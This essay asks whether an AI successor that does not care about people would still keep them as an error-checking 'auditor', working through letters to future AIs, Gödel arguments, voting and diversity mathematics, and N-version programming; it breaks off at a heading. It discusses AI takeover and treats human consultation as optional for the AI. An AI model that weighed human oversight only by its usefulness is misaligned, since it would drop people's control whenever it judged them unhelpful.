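# Humans as an independent check on the knowledge and morals of superior AI minds

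## What is the claim that superior minds would want a human check?

Some writers on the long-term future of artificial intelligence expect people to build minds more capable than their own. A successor is an AI mind, or a population of them, that exceeds humans in general ability and has the power to decide humanity's future. Most of the debate about whether successors would spare people is about whether their values would lead them to care about people. A separate question is whether a successor that did not care at all would still have an instrumental reason to keep people, meaning that they would be useful to it, as a guard dog is to a farmer.

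One proposed use of humans is as a check, meaning a judgment by another mind that can lead a decision-maker to re-examine or change a decision. According to this proposal, people are a different kind of mind from the successor and make different mistakes, so they might notice errors that the successor cannot see in itself.

An outside auditor is the everyday case. The finance department of a large company knows the accounts far better than an auditor who visits for a few weeks. The company gets something from the visit anyway, because the auditor did not prepare the books and does not share the habits of the people who did. An entry that everyone in the department stopped noticing years ago may look odd to a newcomer. (The comparison has a weak spot. Law and investors make most big companies hire auditors, and nobody could make a successor hire anyone. The claim has to be that it would want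 the audit unprompted.)

How much the auditor adds depends on how the two sets of mistakes relate. Two judges make independent errors if one being wrong on a question does not change the chance that the other is wrong. They make correlated errors if they go wrong on the same questions more often than independence would predict, as might happen with an auditor who trained in that same finance department. The extreme case is a shared fault, a flaw present in every copy or relative of a system that makes them all fail together. If the company and its auditor use the same spreadsheet program, with the same bug in its interest calculation, a hundred more auditors using that program will all confirm the wrong figure. Shared faults matter a good deal for successors because software copies exactly, so a successor that polls a million copies of itself may only get its own opinion repeated.

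### The argument in four premises

Nobody seems to have published the argument in full, but it is easy to reconstruct from its parts:

1. A superior mind still makes mistakes that it cannot see from the inside.
2. People make different mistakes.
3. Human dissent can reveal the superior mind's mistakes.
4. Nothing cheaper does the same job.

If all of this holds, a successor has a reason to keep people around and listen to them, because making fewer mistakes helps with almost any goal. Other considerations could still outweigh that reason.

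Each premise has critics. Few people think a successor would be infallible, but a mind that can inspect and rewrite its own workings might find its flaws sooner than any outsider could. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has written about the opposite prospect, a humble superintelligence that takes its own fallibility seriously. The premise that people make different mistakes seems doubtful if successors descend from today's language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, most of it written by people and containing their errors. The premise that dissent reveals mistakes is also open to question, because when a far better judge and a far worse one disagree, the worse one is usually wrong. Most human objections might be false alarms, and the successor would have to pick out the few that were not.

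There are two further replies to the claim that no check requiring fewer resources would suffice. One is that a successor could simulate human reasoning and do without living people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue instead that it could build checkers that are better than people.

### Letters to a future AI

Much of the argument that an AI should preserve humanity because humans are useful to it has appeared in open letters to future AIs, which people publish in the hope that they will end up in training data. In 2023, James D. Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander F. Miller wrote *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence: Reasons to Preserve Humanity*. They argue that the AI may not know its own goals. Training could have changed those goals in ways it has not noticed, or it may have hidden part of them from itself for strategic reasons, such as to keep an enemy from using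 them for blackmail. They conclude that it should leave people alive until it is extremely confident that it understands itself.

Miller and his co-authors suggest that an AI may have dropped a negative sign somewhere if it believes it shares human values and still means to exterminate people. If the AI ranks outcomes by a number, a misplaced minus sign would swap the best outcomes with the worst, but every later step of its reasoning would still be valid. The AI could recheck those steps, find no error, and become extremely confident without being any safer, while a person who heard the plan would object at once.

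The example of the flipped sign is a good one, and it is as close as the letters come to the argument for a check. But Miller and his co-authors do not follow it through. They ask the AI to hold lengthy discussions with people before it acts because, they say, people facing death would value the chance to argue their case, even if the arguments proved futile. They therefore treat the discussion as a kindness to the people, although the flipped sign shows why the AI might need it.

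Chakrabarti (2025), a doctoral researcher at Goldsmiths in London, revised the letter. The new version keeps the warning about the sign, asks the AI to consult a reasonably representative group of people, and adds a recommendation to maintain "a diversity of cognitive approaches", because humans may process information in a way that differs from the AI's and complements it. Chakrabarti presents this only as a possibility, in a passage about how a few people among billions create insights or works far outside the usual range, while the rest sustain the civilisation that makes them possible. The letter therefore supports the idea that people think differently from the AI, but it doesn't go as far as claiming that they could catch errors.

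Chakrabarti also appeals to likeness. In the letter, he suggests that there may be a good deal of continuity between human and AI minds because AI learns from human culture, and that successors are in a sense humanity's "mind children". It is hard to rely fully on both appeals, because the more a successor resembles the people whose writing it learned from, the more of their errors it is likely to share.

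*Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) collects about forty arguments, and both of the other letters draw on it, but it does not appear to include the argument for a human check. Its section on what people could be used for lists helping to run simulations of the human past, sorting garbage, serving as biological computers, and being something to trade with alien AIs, but not reviewing the AI's decisions.

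Parts of the argument appear elsewhere in the document. Turchin tells the AI that it may be working from the wrong goals, that its creators know the correct version, and that if it kills them it will never find out. He adds that trying to change their minds may damage their understanding of those goals, which comes close to requiring that checkers stay independent. In a passage on cooperation, he points out that the staff of a small company could search for bugs and restart the system after it has modified itself. A reader's comment, which Turchin appended, tells the AI that humans "will always be your best beta testers", arguing that a hundred people with one problem will produce at least a hundred solutions.

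Turchin writes mainly for what he calls a Young AI, which is above human level but not yet superintelligent. People could plausibly help an AI at that stage with bugs and restarts. But the argument for a human check depends on people remaining useful to its mature successor, which is much harder to show.

The claim also differs from the option-value argument that all three letters rely on, which is that the successor should not destroy humanity because it may later discover a use for it. That argument weakens as the successor learns more and has fewer uses left to discover. Humanity's specific use as a check could last longer, provided that learning more does not also correct the mistakes the successor cannot see.

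In an email to Turchin, which Turchin also appended, Vladimir Slepnev objected that arguments from humanity's intellectual value only justify keeping "a handful of humans as lab rats". *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a counter-letter with nearly the same title as the 2023 letter, argues against preservation but also concedes that some of the reasons justify keeping some humans, though nowhere near present numbers. The four premises could all be true and still give a reason to keep only a few people. A partial answer is that a handful of captives who learned everything they know from the successor would not offer much of an outside view. That suggests keeping a working society of some size, but not obviously eight billion people.

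Whether a superior AI would want a human check also depends on the resources needed to keep humans alive. Turchin estimates that housing all of humanity in space, at ten tons a person, would take about 100 billion tons of material, less than one part in 100 billion of the easily available matter in the solar system. If that is roughly right, a human check would need to provide only a small benefit to justify using that material, but it would also have to be better than the alternatives.

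The more familiar instrumental argument is that successors would keep people to trade with them. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) doubt this in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, arguing that gains from trade protect people only if the AIs lack the will or the opportunity to eliminate them and trade with a better partner instead. Their example is the British working horse, whose numbers fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924 because, once engines had arrived, the wage a horse could earn no longer covered its feed.

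The successor could replace people as checkers, as engines replaced horses, if it can make a mind that reasons better than people and also makes different mistakes from its own. An engine replaces a horse by doing the same work for less, but people would be useful as checkers because they are wrong in different places from the successor. A better reasoner built along the successor's own lines would not have that quality.

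### The argument from Gödel's theorem

An older argument, from the philosopher J. R. Lucas, makes a much stronger claim. It is meant to prove that every machine misses some truth that people can recognize. Lucas was arguing about the nature of mind, but others have since used his argument as a reason why machines would need people.

The claim starts from a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel about formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms and fixed rules for deriving further statements from them, and it is consistent if it never yields a contradiction. For any consistent system that can handle simple arithmetic and whose rules a machine could follow, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence in the system that amounts to "this sentence is unprovable in the system". A consistent system cannot prove this sentence, because doing so would lead to a contradiction. The sentence is therefore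 unprovable in the system, and since that is what it states, it is true.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, applied Gödel's theorem to minds. He argued that a machine works by fixed rules, so it is a formal system, and there will be a sentence that it can never produce as true but that people can see is true. He concluded that no machine can be a complete model of the mind. He later described the argument as a recipe for refuting any particular machine theory of mind that someone proposes, and denied that it made minds uniformly better than machines (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*). Still, if the argument worked, it would establish that every AI misses something and that people can point it out.

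The argument fails because the theorem shows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and a capable machine can prove that conditional statement as well as any person can. To get further than the machine, the person has to know that the machine is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper came out, and it is especially strong for a successor, whose workings no person could survey. Even earlier, Alan Turing answered that people have asserted without proof that the human intellect is free of such limits. *Refuting Lucas*, a set of lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, treats this answer as decisive. If human reasoning also follows rules, however complicated, then it has an unprovable sentence of its own, and perhaps a machine could see that this sentence is true.

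Even if Lucas were right, the successor would be missing a contrived statement of arithmetic that is unlikely to affect any practical decision. It could get that statement without human help by building a second machine that has it as an extra axiom. The second machine would be missing a different statement, which a third could include as an axiom. The construction requires a view from outside the system, but a machine can provide that view.

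Turchin includes a related argument, drawn from the physicist Roger Penrose, that human consciousness may be a special kind of quantum computer, so an AI would benefit from keeping people and giving them creative tasks. He concedes that a mature AI could find any such mechanism and exploit it without humans. The argument for a human check is stronger if it doesn't rely on a special human faculty. It requires only that people and their AI successors make different mistakes, and whether they do is an empirical question.

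### Facts and aims, advice and authority

The usefulness of a check depends on what it checks. An epistemic check covers facts and reasoning, such as whether a bridge will stand, while a moral check covers aims and values, such as whether the bridge should go through the middle of a village. Auditors generally provide only the first kind, reviewing a company's figures without commenting on whether it should sell cigarettes.

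Observation often settles factual disagreements, such as whether a bridge will stand, so a successor could track how often human warnings had been worth heeding. Moral disagreements can't be checked this way, and whether a human objection even counts as evidence depends on what the successor is trying to do. In the flipped-sign case, if the successor means to serve human values, people's horror at its plan is direct evidence that something has gone wrong. If it wants only to make as many paperclips as possible (the stock example of an AI whose goal has nothing to do with human welfare), the same horror reveals nothing that it would regard as a mistake. Turchin tries to address this by telling the AI that its creators know its correct goals, but this would persuade only an AI that already prefers the goals its makers intended to the ones it has.

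The letters also raise the possibility of a universal morality that science or mathematics might discover. If people had some grasp of it, their moral judgment could be relevant to a successor of any kind. Chakrabarti, like Miller and his co-authors, instead uses the idea to suggest that preserving life might have value under such a morality.

Finally, a reason to consult people does not give them a right to decide. A successor that consults people hears their objection and reconsiders its reasoning, but may then proceed as planned. Deference would mean letting human judgment settle the matter. In the letter, Chakrabarti asks for consultation, in which the AI talks to a reasonably large number of reflective people and has the best possible reasons for whatever it then does. Chakrabarti even allows for an AI that controls the future of the accessible universe, so long as there is minimal risk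 of its killing or enslaving people, greatly increasing their suffering or ruining their ecosystem.

A right for people to decide would need another basis, perhaps that the lives at stake are their own, and it would hold even if their judgment were poor. But if a successor found that human objections never improved its decisions, it would no longer have an instrumental reason to ask for them.

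## When does a weaker judge's opinion improve a stronger judge's decision?

Whether human objections could ever improve a far better judge's decisions depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 99% of the time, a person does so 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. On a question where yes and no looked equally likely beforehand, the AI answers yes and the person answers no.

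Bayes's rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, is easiest to apply with odds. Before the person speaks, the odds that the AI is right are 99 to 1. The person disagrees with 30% of the AI's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones (on a yes-or-no question, anyone who disagrees with a wrong answer is right). Disagreement is therefore 70/30, or about 2.33, times as likely if the AI is wrong. Dividing 99 by 2.33 gives odds of about 42 to 1, or a 97.7% chance that the AI is right, so the AI still answers yes but is slightly less sure.

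Each further independent dissenter divides the odds that the AI is right by 2.33. The AI is still 59% likely to be right after five dissenters, but 38% likely after six, so it takes six unanimous dissenters to overturn its answer. All six would dissent on about two questions in a thousand, and the AI would have been right on nearly four in ten of those. Always deferring to a unanimous panel of six would raise the AI's accuracy from 99% to about 99.05%.

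The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding, and it is zero if nothing one might learn would change the decision. So a single person's vote is worthless to an AI that only has to pick the more likely answer, but it can be worth something when acting requires more confidence. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, model a project that pays 1 if it succeeds and costs some fraction of 1, so it is worth doing only if the probability of success exceeds the cost. If the cost is 0.98, the AI should go ahead at 99% and stop at 97.7%, so a mediocre judge whose dissent lowers its estimate from 99% to 97.7% changes its decision. The average profit only rises from 0.010 to 0.011, because most of the projects stopped by the dissent would have succeeded.

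### How much weight each vote should get

The same reasoning gives the best way to combine the answers of any number of independent judges. An answer from a judge with accuracy p multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by p/(1−p). Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so each judge gets a weight of log(p/(1−p)), called the log-odds weight. The best decision is yes if the judges who answered yes have a greater total weight than those who answered no.

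The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this rule in 1982. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) also credits a proof that Shapley wrote in 1979. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) traces the rule to engineers and computer scientists who were working on other problems in the 1960s and early 1970s. In natural logarithms, the AI's weight is 4.60 and the person's is 0.85. The AI's weight is 5.4 times the person's, so it takes six people to outweigh it.

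A judge's weight depends only on that judge's own accuracy, but whether the judge can change the result also depends on the other judges' weights. In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three judges have accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, and the best rule is to let the third decide alone, because the other two weights add up to less than the third. With only two judges, the better one always decides. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives a short proof. If the better judge has accuracy p₁ and the other p₂, the weighted vote is right with probability p₁p₂ + p₁(1−p₂), which equals p₁.

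Weak judges matter more when strong ones disagree. Shapley and Grofman take five people with accuracies of 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60%. Either of the best two would be right 90% of the time alone, and a simple majority of all five would be right 87.7% of the time. Letting the best two decide when they agree, and the other three break ties, gives 92.7%. By the same arithmetic, if a successor had a second AI that was also 99% accurate and truly independent of it, a 70% person could break their ties and raise accuracy from 99% to 99.4%. That is far more than the panel of six achieved against one AI. (A third independent AI would break the ties better still.)

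### Why a large crowd may not help

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is the classic reason to expect that if six people can outvote the AI, a few billion can do so easily. If voters are independent and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, then a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty. A majority vote of 31 independent people who are each right 70% of the time would be right slightly more than 99% of the time. With 101 of them, the majority would make fewer than two errors per 100,000 questions.

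The theorem assumes equal ability, so it does not directly cover a group of one successor and many people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls unequal competence the main threat to the idea that larger groups are more reliable, because new members may be much worse than existing ones. Log-odds weights correct for unequal competence, but they still rely on the assumption of independence, which is the bigger problem here.

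Voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they have seen the same evidence and learned the same concepts. If that evidence is misleading, adding more people who rely on it only makes the wrong majority larger. In the encyclopedia's more realistic version of the theorem, as the group grows, its accuracy approaches but does not exceed the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they are neutral.

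A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish gives a rough idea of how much a crowd loses this way. Let ρ be the average correlation between two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. Then n people are equivalent to n/(1+(n−1)ρ) independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent errors, each with variance v, leaves a variance of v/n. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance is v(1+(n−1)ρ)/n instead. Setting this equal to v/m and solving for m gives m, the effective number of judges.

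The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large n becomes. At a correlation of 0.3, ten people count as 2.7 independent judges, while a hundred people and eight billion people both count as about 3.3. Overturning the AI's answer takes 5.4 independent judges, so by this approximation no crowd can do it at that correlation. If all of humanity answered no, the AI would still be about 85% sure of yes. A large enough crowd could overturn the AI's answer only if the correlation were below about 0.18.

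Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached the same kind of result for numerical estimates. It also applies to AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine language models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and *SynthAVE* (2026) reports about 2.6 from 21 model configurations. A successor AI that polled related models would face the same limit.

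The approximation can be badly off, though, because the same correlation can arise in different ways. Suppose that on 30% of questions everyone adopts one shared opinion, which is right 70% of the time, and that on the rest everyone thinks independently. The correlation is 0.3. A huge crowd would be unanimous only on the shared questions, so its unanimous dissent would count for as much as one person's and leave the AI 97.7% confident. Suppose instead that questions vary smoothly in how hard people find them, from obvious to misleading. With the same average accuracy and the same correlation (and a beta distribution for the difficulty), about a hundred unanimous dissenters would be enough to overturn the AI's answer. So a successor would need to know why people agree with each other as well as how correlated their opinions are.

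Copying is especially harmful to a group's accuracy. Grofman and colleagues describe a large group whose members are each right 60% of the time but copy one leader, who is also right 60% of the time, on a fifth of their votes. When the leader is wrong, only 48% of the group votes correctly (60% of the 80% who think for themselves), so the leader in effect decides the outcome of every vote and the group is no more accurate than one member. If the leader were the AI, a majority vote of such people would only repeat the AI's answer.

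Correlation can also be negative, meaning that one judge tends to be right where another is wrong. Shapley and Grofman imagine three judges, one of whom is certain to be wrong on each question, though nobody knows which. If the other two are each right 90% of the time, then each of the three is right 60% of the time overall. Three independent judges with 60% accuracy would be right 65% of the time by majority vote, while these three are right 81% of the time. Their unanimous verdicts are always wrong, because one of them always is. The example is artificial, but it shows how much poor judges can achieve together if they err on different questions.

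### Averaging numerical estimates

For numerical judgments, such as how much load a bridge will bear, the usual argument for diversity is the social scientist Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem. According to the theorem, the squared error of the average estimate equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their variance, which Page calls their diversity. This is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any set of estimates, whether or not they are independent. In *Making the Difference*, Page argues more broadly that people with diverse tools can outperform people of high ability at prediction and problem solving.

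The identity guarantees that a crowd does at least as well as its average member, which is little help to a judge who is far better than average. Suppose the true figure is 100, the AI estimates 101 and a person estimates 80. Their squared errors are 1 and 400, which average about 200. The mean of their estimates is 90.5, and its squared error is about 90. The pair therefore beats its average member, but the AI would have done much better alone. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles in the theorem. If everyone's estimate is perfect, the average is perfect without any diversity, but diversity can't make an average perfect without also raising the individual errors that it offsets.

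An AI would weight the two estimates rather than take a plain average. If the person's typical error is 20 times the AI's and the errors are independent, the best weight for the person's estimate is 1/401, which reduces the AI's expected squared error by about 0.25%. A correlation of only 0.05 between their errors reduces the best weight to zero. At higher correlations the weight is negative, and the AI should move its estimate slightly away from the person's, because when the person's estimate is much too high, the AI's is likely to be a little too high as well.

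In principle, even a poor adviser whose errors correlate with the decision-maker's is useful, if the decision-maker knows exactly how the errors relate. Byun and Wilder prove this for a person who takes advice from an AI, and their algebra works equally well with the roles reversed. They also consider a decision-maker who is unsure how good the adviser is and wants a rule for using the advice that cannot make decisions worse. If the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and the advice has at least some minimum connection with the truth, such a rule exists. If the errors are positively correlated, it exists only when the decision-maker's own judgment is noisy enough, and a better decision-maker can tolerate less correlation. A successor's judgment would presumably have very little noise, so the rule would exist only if its human advisers' errors had little or no positive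 correlation with its own.

### People as alarms

A weaker judge can help a stronger one by flagging a few questions for it to look into, as an outside auditor flags a few entries for the finance department. The flags only have to direct the attention of the stronger judge, who still makes the decision. A voter, by contrast, has to answer every question, and the answers count towards the verdict.

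Suppose again that the AI is wrong 1% of the time, and compare two people. The first, the sharp alarm, objects to 90% of the AI's errors and 1% of its correct answers. The second, the blunt alarm, objects to 70% of the AI's errors and 30% of its correct answers. Over 10,000 decisions, their results would be as follows.

| | Sharp alarm | Blunt alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged (out of 100) | 90 | 70 |
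| Correct decisions flagged (out of 9,900) | 99 | 2,970 |
| Chance that a flagged decision is wrong | 48% | 2.3% |
| Chance that an unflagged decision is wrong | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The blunt alarm is the voter who is right 70% of the time and objects whenever they disagree with the AI. The AI is right in 97.7% of those disagreements, so the objection is correct in only 2.3%. The sharp alarm is correct 48% of the time when it sounds, but it would still lose a vote, because the AI's answer remains slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Even so, an engineer would not open a bridge after a warning that is right about half the time.

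Someone who could answer only 70% of the questions correctly might still give reliable warnings if they objected only when something looked plainly wrong. Only trials can show whether people can do that with a superior AI's work.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to who would make a good alarm. The AI fails on only 1% of all questions, so a person who is right 70% of the time overall might be right on all of those failures or none of them, with little effect on their overall accuracy. If they were right on none, their dissent would prove that the AI was right. False alarms matter at least as much. If the blunt alarm caught every error but still objected to 30% of correct answers, only about 3% of flagged decisions would be wrong. If it caught the same 70% of errors as before but objected to just 1% of correct answers, 41% of flagged decisions would be wrong.

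### When it is worth checking again

Rechecking a decision is worthwhile if the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss that the recheck would prevent, exceeds the resources that the recheck uses. Suppose each error loses 100 units, each recheck uses 5, and a recheck always finds the error if there is one. Without an alarm, the AI's 100 errors lose 10,000 units, and rechecking all 10,000 decisions would use 50,000, so it is better to recheck none. With the sharp alarm, the AI uses 945 units to recheck 189 decisions and loses another 1,000 to the ten errors that nobody flagged, so its total falls from 10,000 to 1,945. Following the blunt alarm would use 15,200 units on rechecks to save 7,000, so the AI should ignore it, and the value of the information is zero.

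An alarm is useful only if the cost of a check, as a share of the loss from an error, lies between the chance of error when the alarm is silent and the chance of error when it sounds. That range is 0.1% to 48% for the sharp alarm and 0.4% to 2.3% for the blunt one. If the stakes are so high that this share falls below the range, the successor should recheck the decision whether or not anyone objects. An objection then helps only if it prompts a deeper or different check from the one already planned.

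The most generous assumption in this calculation is that re-examination always finds the error. The argument for a human check depends most on errors that a successor can't detect by itself, and it would probably miss those again. If re-examination found only one error in ten, the AI would spend 945 units to save 900, and even the sharp alarm would no longer be worth acting on. An objection that points to the faulty step could therefore be much more useful than one that says only that something is wrong.

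A successor would also have to find out which people are good at catching its errors. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, note that the log-odds rule is optimal when everyone's accuracy is known, but that the problem is harder when accuracy has to be estimated from past performance. Grofman and colleagues suggest scoring each person by how often they agree with the majority, which works tolerably for independent peers. But if a successor scored people by how often they agreed with it, it would mark them wrong every time they caught one of its errors. It would need cases in which the truth came out later by some other route, and there may be few of those for errors it has never noticed.

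### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave a well-known example of a useful warning from a weaker judge in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. According to a formula, a certain professor has a 90% chance of going to the movies tonight. Then the professor's doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg, and anyone would set the formula aside. The doctor may be hopeless at predicting how professors spend their evenings, but knows a decisive, easily confirmed fact that the formula doesn't take into account.

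Meehl did not mean this as a general defence of overruling formulas. He and his colleagues later argued that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many "broken legs", and would be more accurate if they left the formula alone. In other words, these clinicians overestimate how well they can recognise real exceptions.

A successor would probably hear about the leg before the doctor did. Once someone has pointed out that legs matter, it can include them in every future prediction, so that warning is useful only once. People would remain useful only if they kept noticing things the successor did not know it was missing. The flipped sign is a slightly different case. The person who objects to the plan can help without knowing any fact the AI lacks, because their sense of which conclusions are monstrous still works and the AI's has been reversed.

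### Helping a solver that is stuck

The best-known mathematical argument that weaker minds can help stronger ones comes from Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Hong and Page found that a randomly selected team did better than a team of the best individual performers, a result they summarized as "diversity trumps ability". They explained that the best performers in a large pool tend to resemble each other.

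In their model, a problem is a set of possible solutions with different values. A solver is a fixed rule that starts from one solution and either moves to a better one or stays put. Team members take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until none can improve the result.

In a small example from Romaniega, four solutions, A, B, C and D, are worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. Solver 1 can move from A to B and from C to D, solver 2 only from B to C, and solver 3 only from A to B. Working alone from a random start, solver 1 averages 0.75 and the other two about 0.69 each. Starting from A, solver 1 gets stuck at B, and so would any number of copies of it. Solver 2 can move from B to C, which lets solver 1 finish at D. Solver 3 is as able as solver 2 by the usual measure, but it doesn't help because it gets stuck at B too.

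The theorem assumes that every solver sometimes fails, that every solution short of the best can be improved by at least one solver, and that one solver is better on average than all the others. It also allows unlimited copies of each solver. Under these conditions, a large enough random team beats an equally large team of the best performers from a much larger random draw.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked this theorem in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She shows that it is false as stated, because it also needs the assumption that no two solutions have the same value, and argues that the corrected version is trivial. Suppose there are six solvers, and the same solver can be picked more than once. One group is fifty random picks, and the other is the best fifty of 10,000 random picks. The first group will almost certainly include all six solvers, who by assumption always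 succeed together. The second will almost certainly be fifty copies of the best solver, who by assumption sometimes fails.

Thompson also reran the computer simulation that Hong and Page published with the theorem, in which ten random solvers beat the ten best out of 6,840. She got the same result, but the teams she assembled to have the greatest possible diversity, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the median random team. She concluded that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists have long known.

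Her critics have mostly defended the model's usefulness. Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls her mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but accepts that her point about randomization has considerable value. Daniel Singer replies in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that diversity does explain the random teams' success, and that her argument fails because of how it measures diversity. Reijula and Kuorikoski replicated the models and conclude in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* describes when random groups tend to be more diverse than groups of experts, for example when a problem has many dead ends and there are many possible ways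 to search.

Romaniega sides with Thompson and adds an "ability trumps diversity" theorem, using assumptions he considers more realistic, including that no problem-solver can be copied. For AI successors, though, copying is the least objectionable assumption in the argument Thompson criticizes. Thompson is right that a company can't hire fifty copies of its best applicant, but a successor could run fifty copies of itself, and they would all get stuck in the same place.

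Two other assumptions are the problem. The first is that whenever the best solver is stuck, somebody else can improve on its solution. The theorem takes this for granted, but a proponent of the human check has to show that people could do it for a successor. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* notes that ability has tended to matter more than diversity in hard technical or mathematical problems, which suggests that people would be least likely to improve on a successor's solutions to those problems.

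The second assumption is that no solver ever makes a solution worse. All of them rank the solutions the same way and move only when they find a better one, so the team never wastes time on a bad suggestion. Real human advisers would often propose moving from B back to A, and the successor would have to spend time checking each proposal before it found the one that led to C.

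## Do minds of different design and origin make different mistakes?

The argument for a human check assumes that people and their AI successors make mistakes on different questions. Some engineers have made a similar assumption about computer programs. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write a program from the same specification. A computer then runs every version on each input and uses the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and their errors are independent, two given versions will fail together on only one input in a million. The Airbus A310 uses two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and any large difference between their outputs disconnects the system so that backup procedures can take over.

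### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of this assumption is in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program that reads simulated radar echoes, checks fifteen conditions, many of them geometrical, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each version had to pass 200 tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

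Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as the roughly 126 expected if the programs had the same individual failure rates but independent errors. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together.

Where the programmers studied made no obvious difference, since all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then turned up at both universities. One of these faults was in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is either 180 degrees or zero, but more than one student dealt with only one of the two cases. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several of the same mistakes as the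 others. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

The experiment used one small program, written by students, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not apply to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* later accused some of these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

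### How separate work can fail together

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that programs written by people who never communicate might still fail on the same inputs, simply because some inputs are harder than others.

Imagine everyone who might take on the programming job, and let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose program would fail on input x. The chance that a randomly chosen program fails is the average of θ(x) over all the inputs. Two programs chosen separately both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², so their overall chance of failing together is the average of θ(x)². The average of a square is larger than the square of the average, and the difference between them is the variance:

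chance that both fail = (chance that one fails)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, joint failures are more common than independence predicts.

Suppose that 10% of inputs are tricky, that a tenth of programs fail on each tricky input, and that no program fails on the others. A program picked at random then fails on 1% of all inputs. Two such programs can fail together only on a tricky input, where the chance is 10% of 10%, or 1%. Since a tenth of inputs are tricky, they fail together on 0.1% of all inputs, ten times the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent. If one program fails, the input must be tricky, so the chance that the other fails too rises from 1% to 10%.

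A majority vote among three such programs fails on 0.28% of inputs. That is lower than the 1% for a single program, but about nine times the 0.03% expected if the programs failed independently. Voting also makes failure more likely on any input that most programs get wrong. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a majority of three will fail on it about 65% of the time.

### Methods with different hard cases

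Eckhardt and Lee drew all their programmers from one pool, so every programmer was prone to fail on the same inputs. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programmers who use different methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Each method now has its own θ, and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance:

chance that both fail = (chance that A fails) × (chance that B fails) + covariance of θ for A and θ for B

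The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than if their errors were independent.

In the example, suppose each method has its own tricky 10% of inputs. If both methods have the same tricky inputs, the programs fail together on 0.1% of inputs, as before. If the tricky sets overlap only by chance, 1% of inputs are tricky for both methods, and the programs fail together on 0.01%, as independence predicts. If the sets don't overlap at all, the programs never fail together.

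Littlewood drew the same conclusion in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* from a model of hardware, where engineers can force components to differ instead of hoping that they will. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* draws a similar distinction between the two software models. The original covers teams that are free to work as they choose, and the extension covers teams that a higher authority requires to work differently.

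To evaluate humans as a check, we should measure the covariance between human and successor errors across questions. People and successors would differ in design, but that isn't enough if both find the same questions hard. People need only do better on the questions the successor finds hard than their general record would suggest, even if they aren't good at all of them.

### AI programmers

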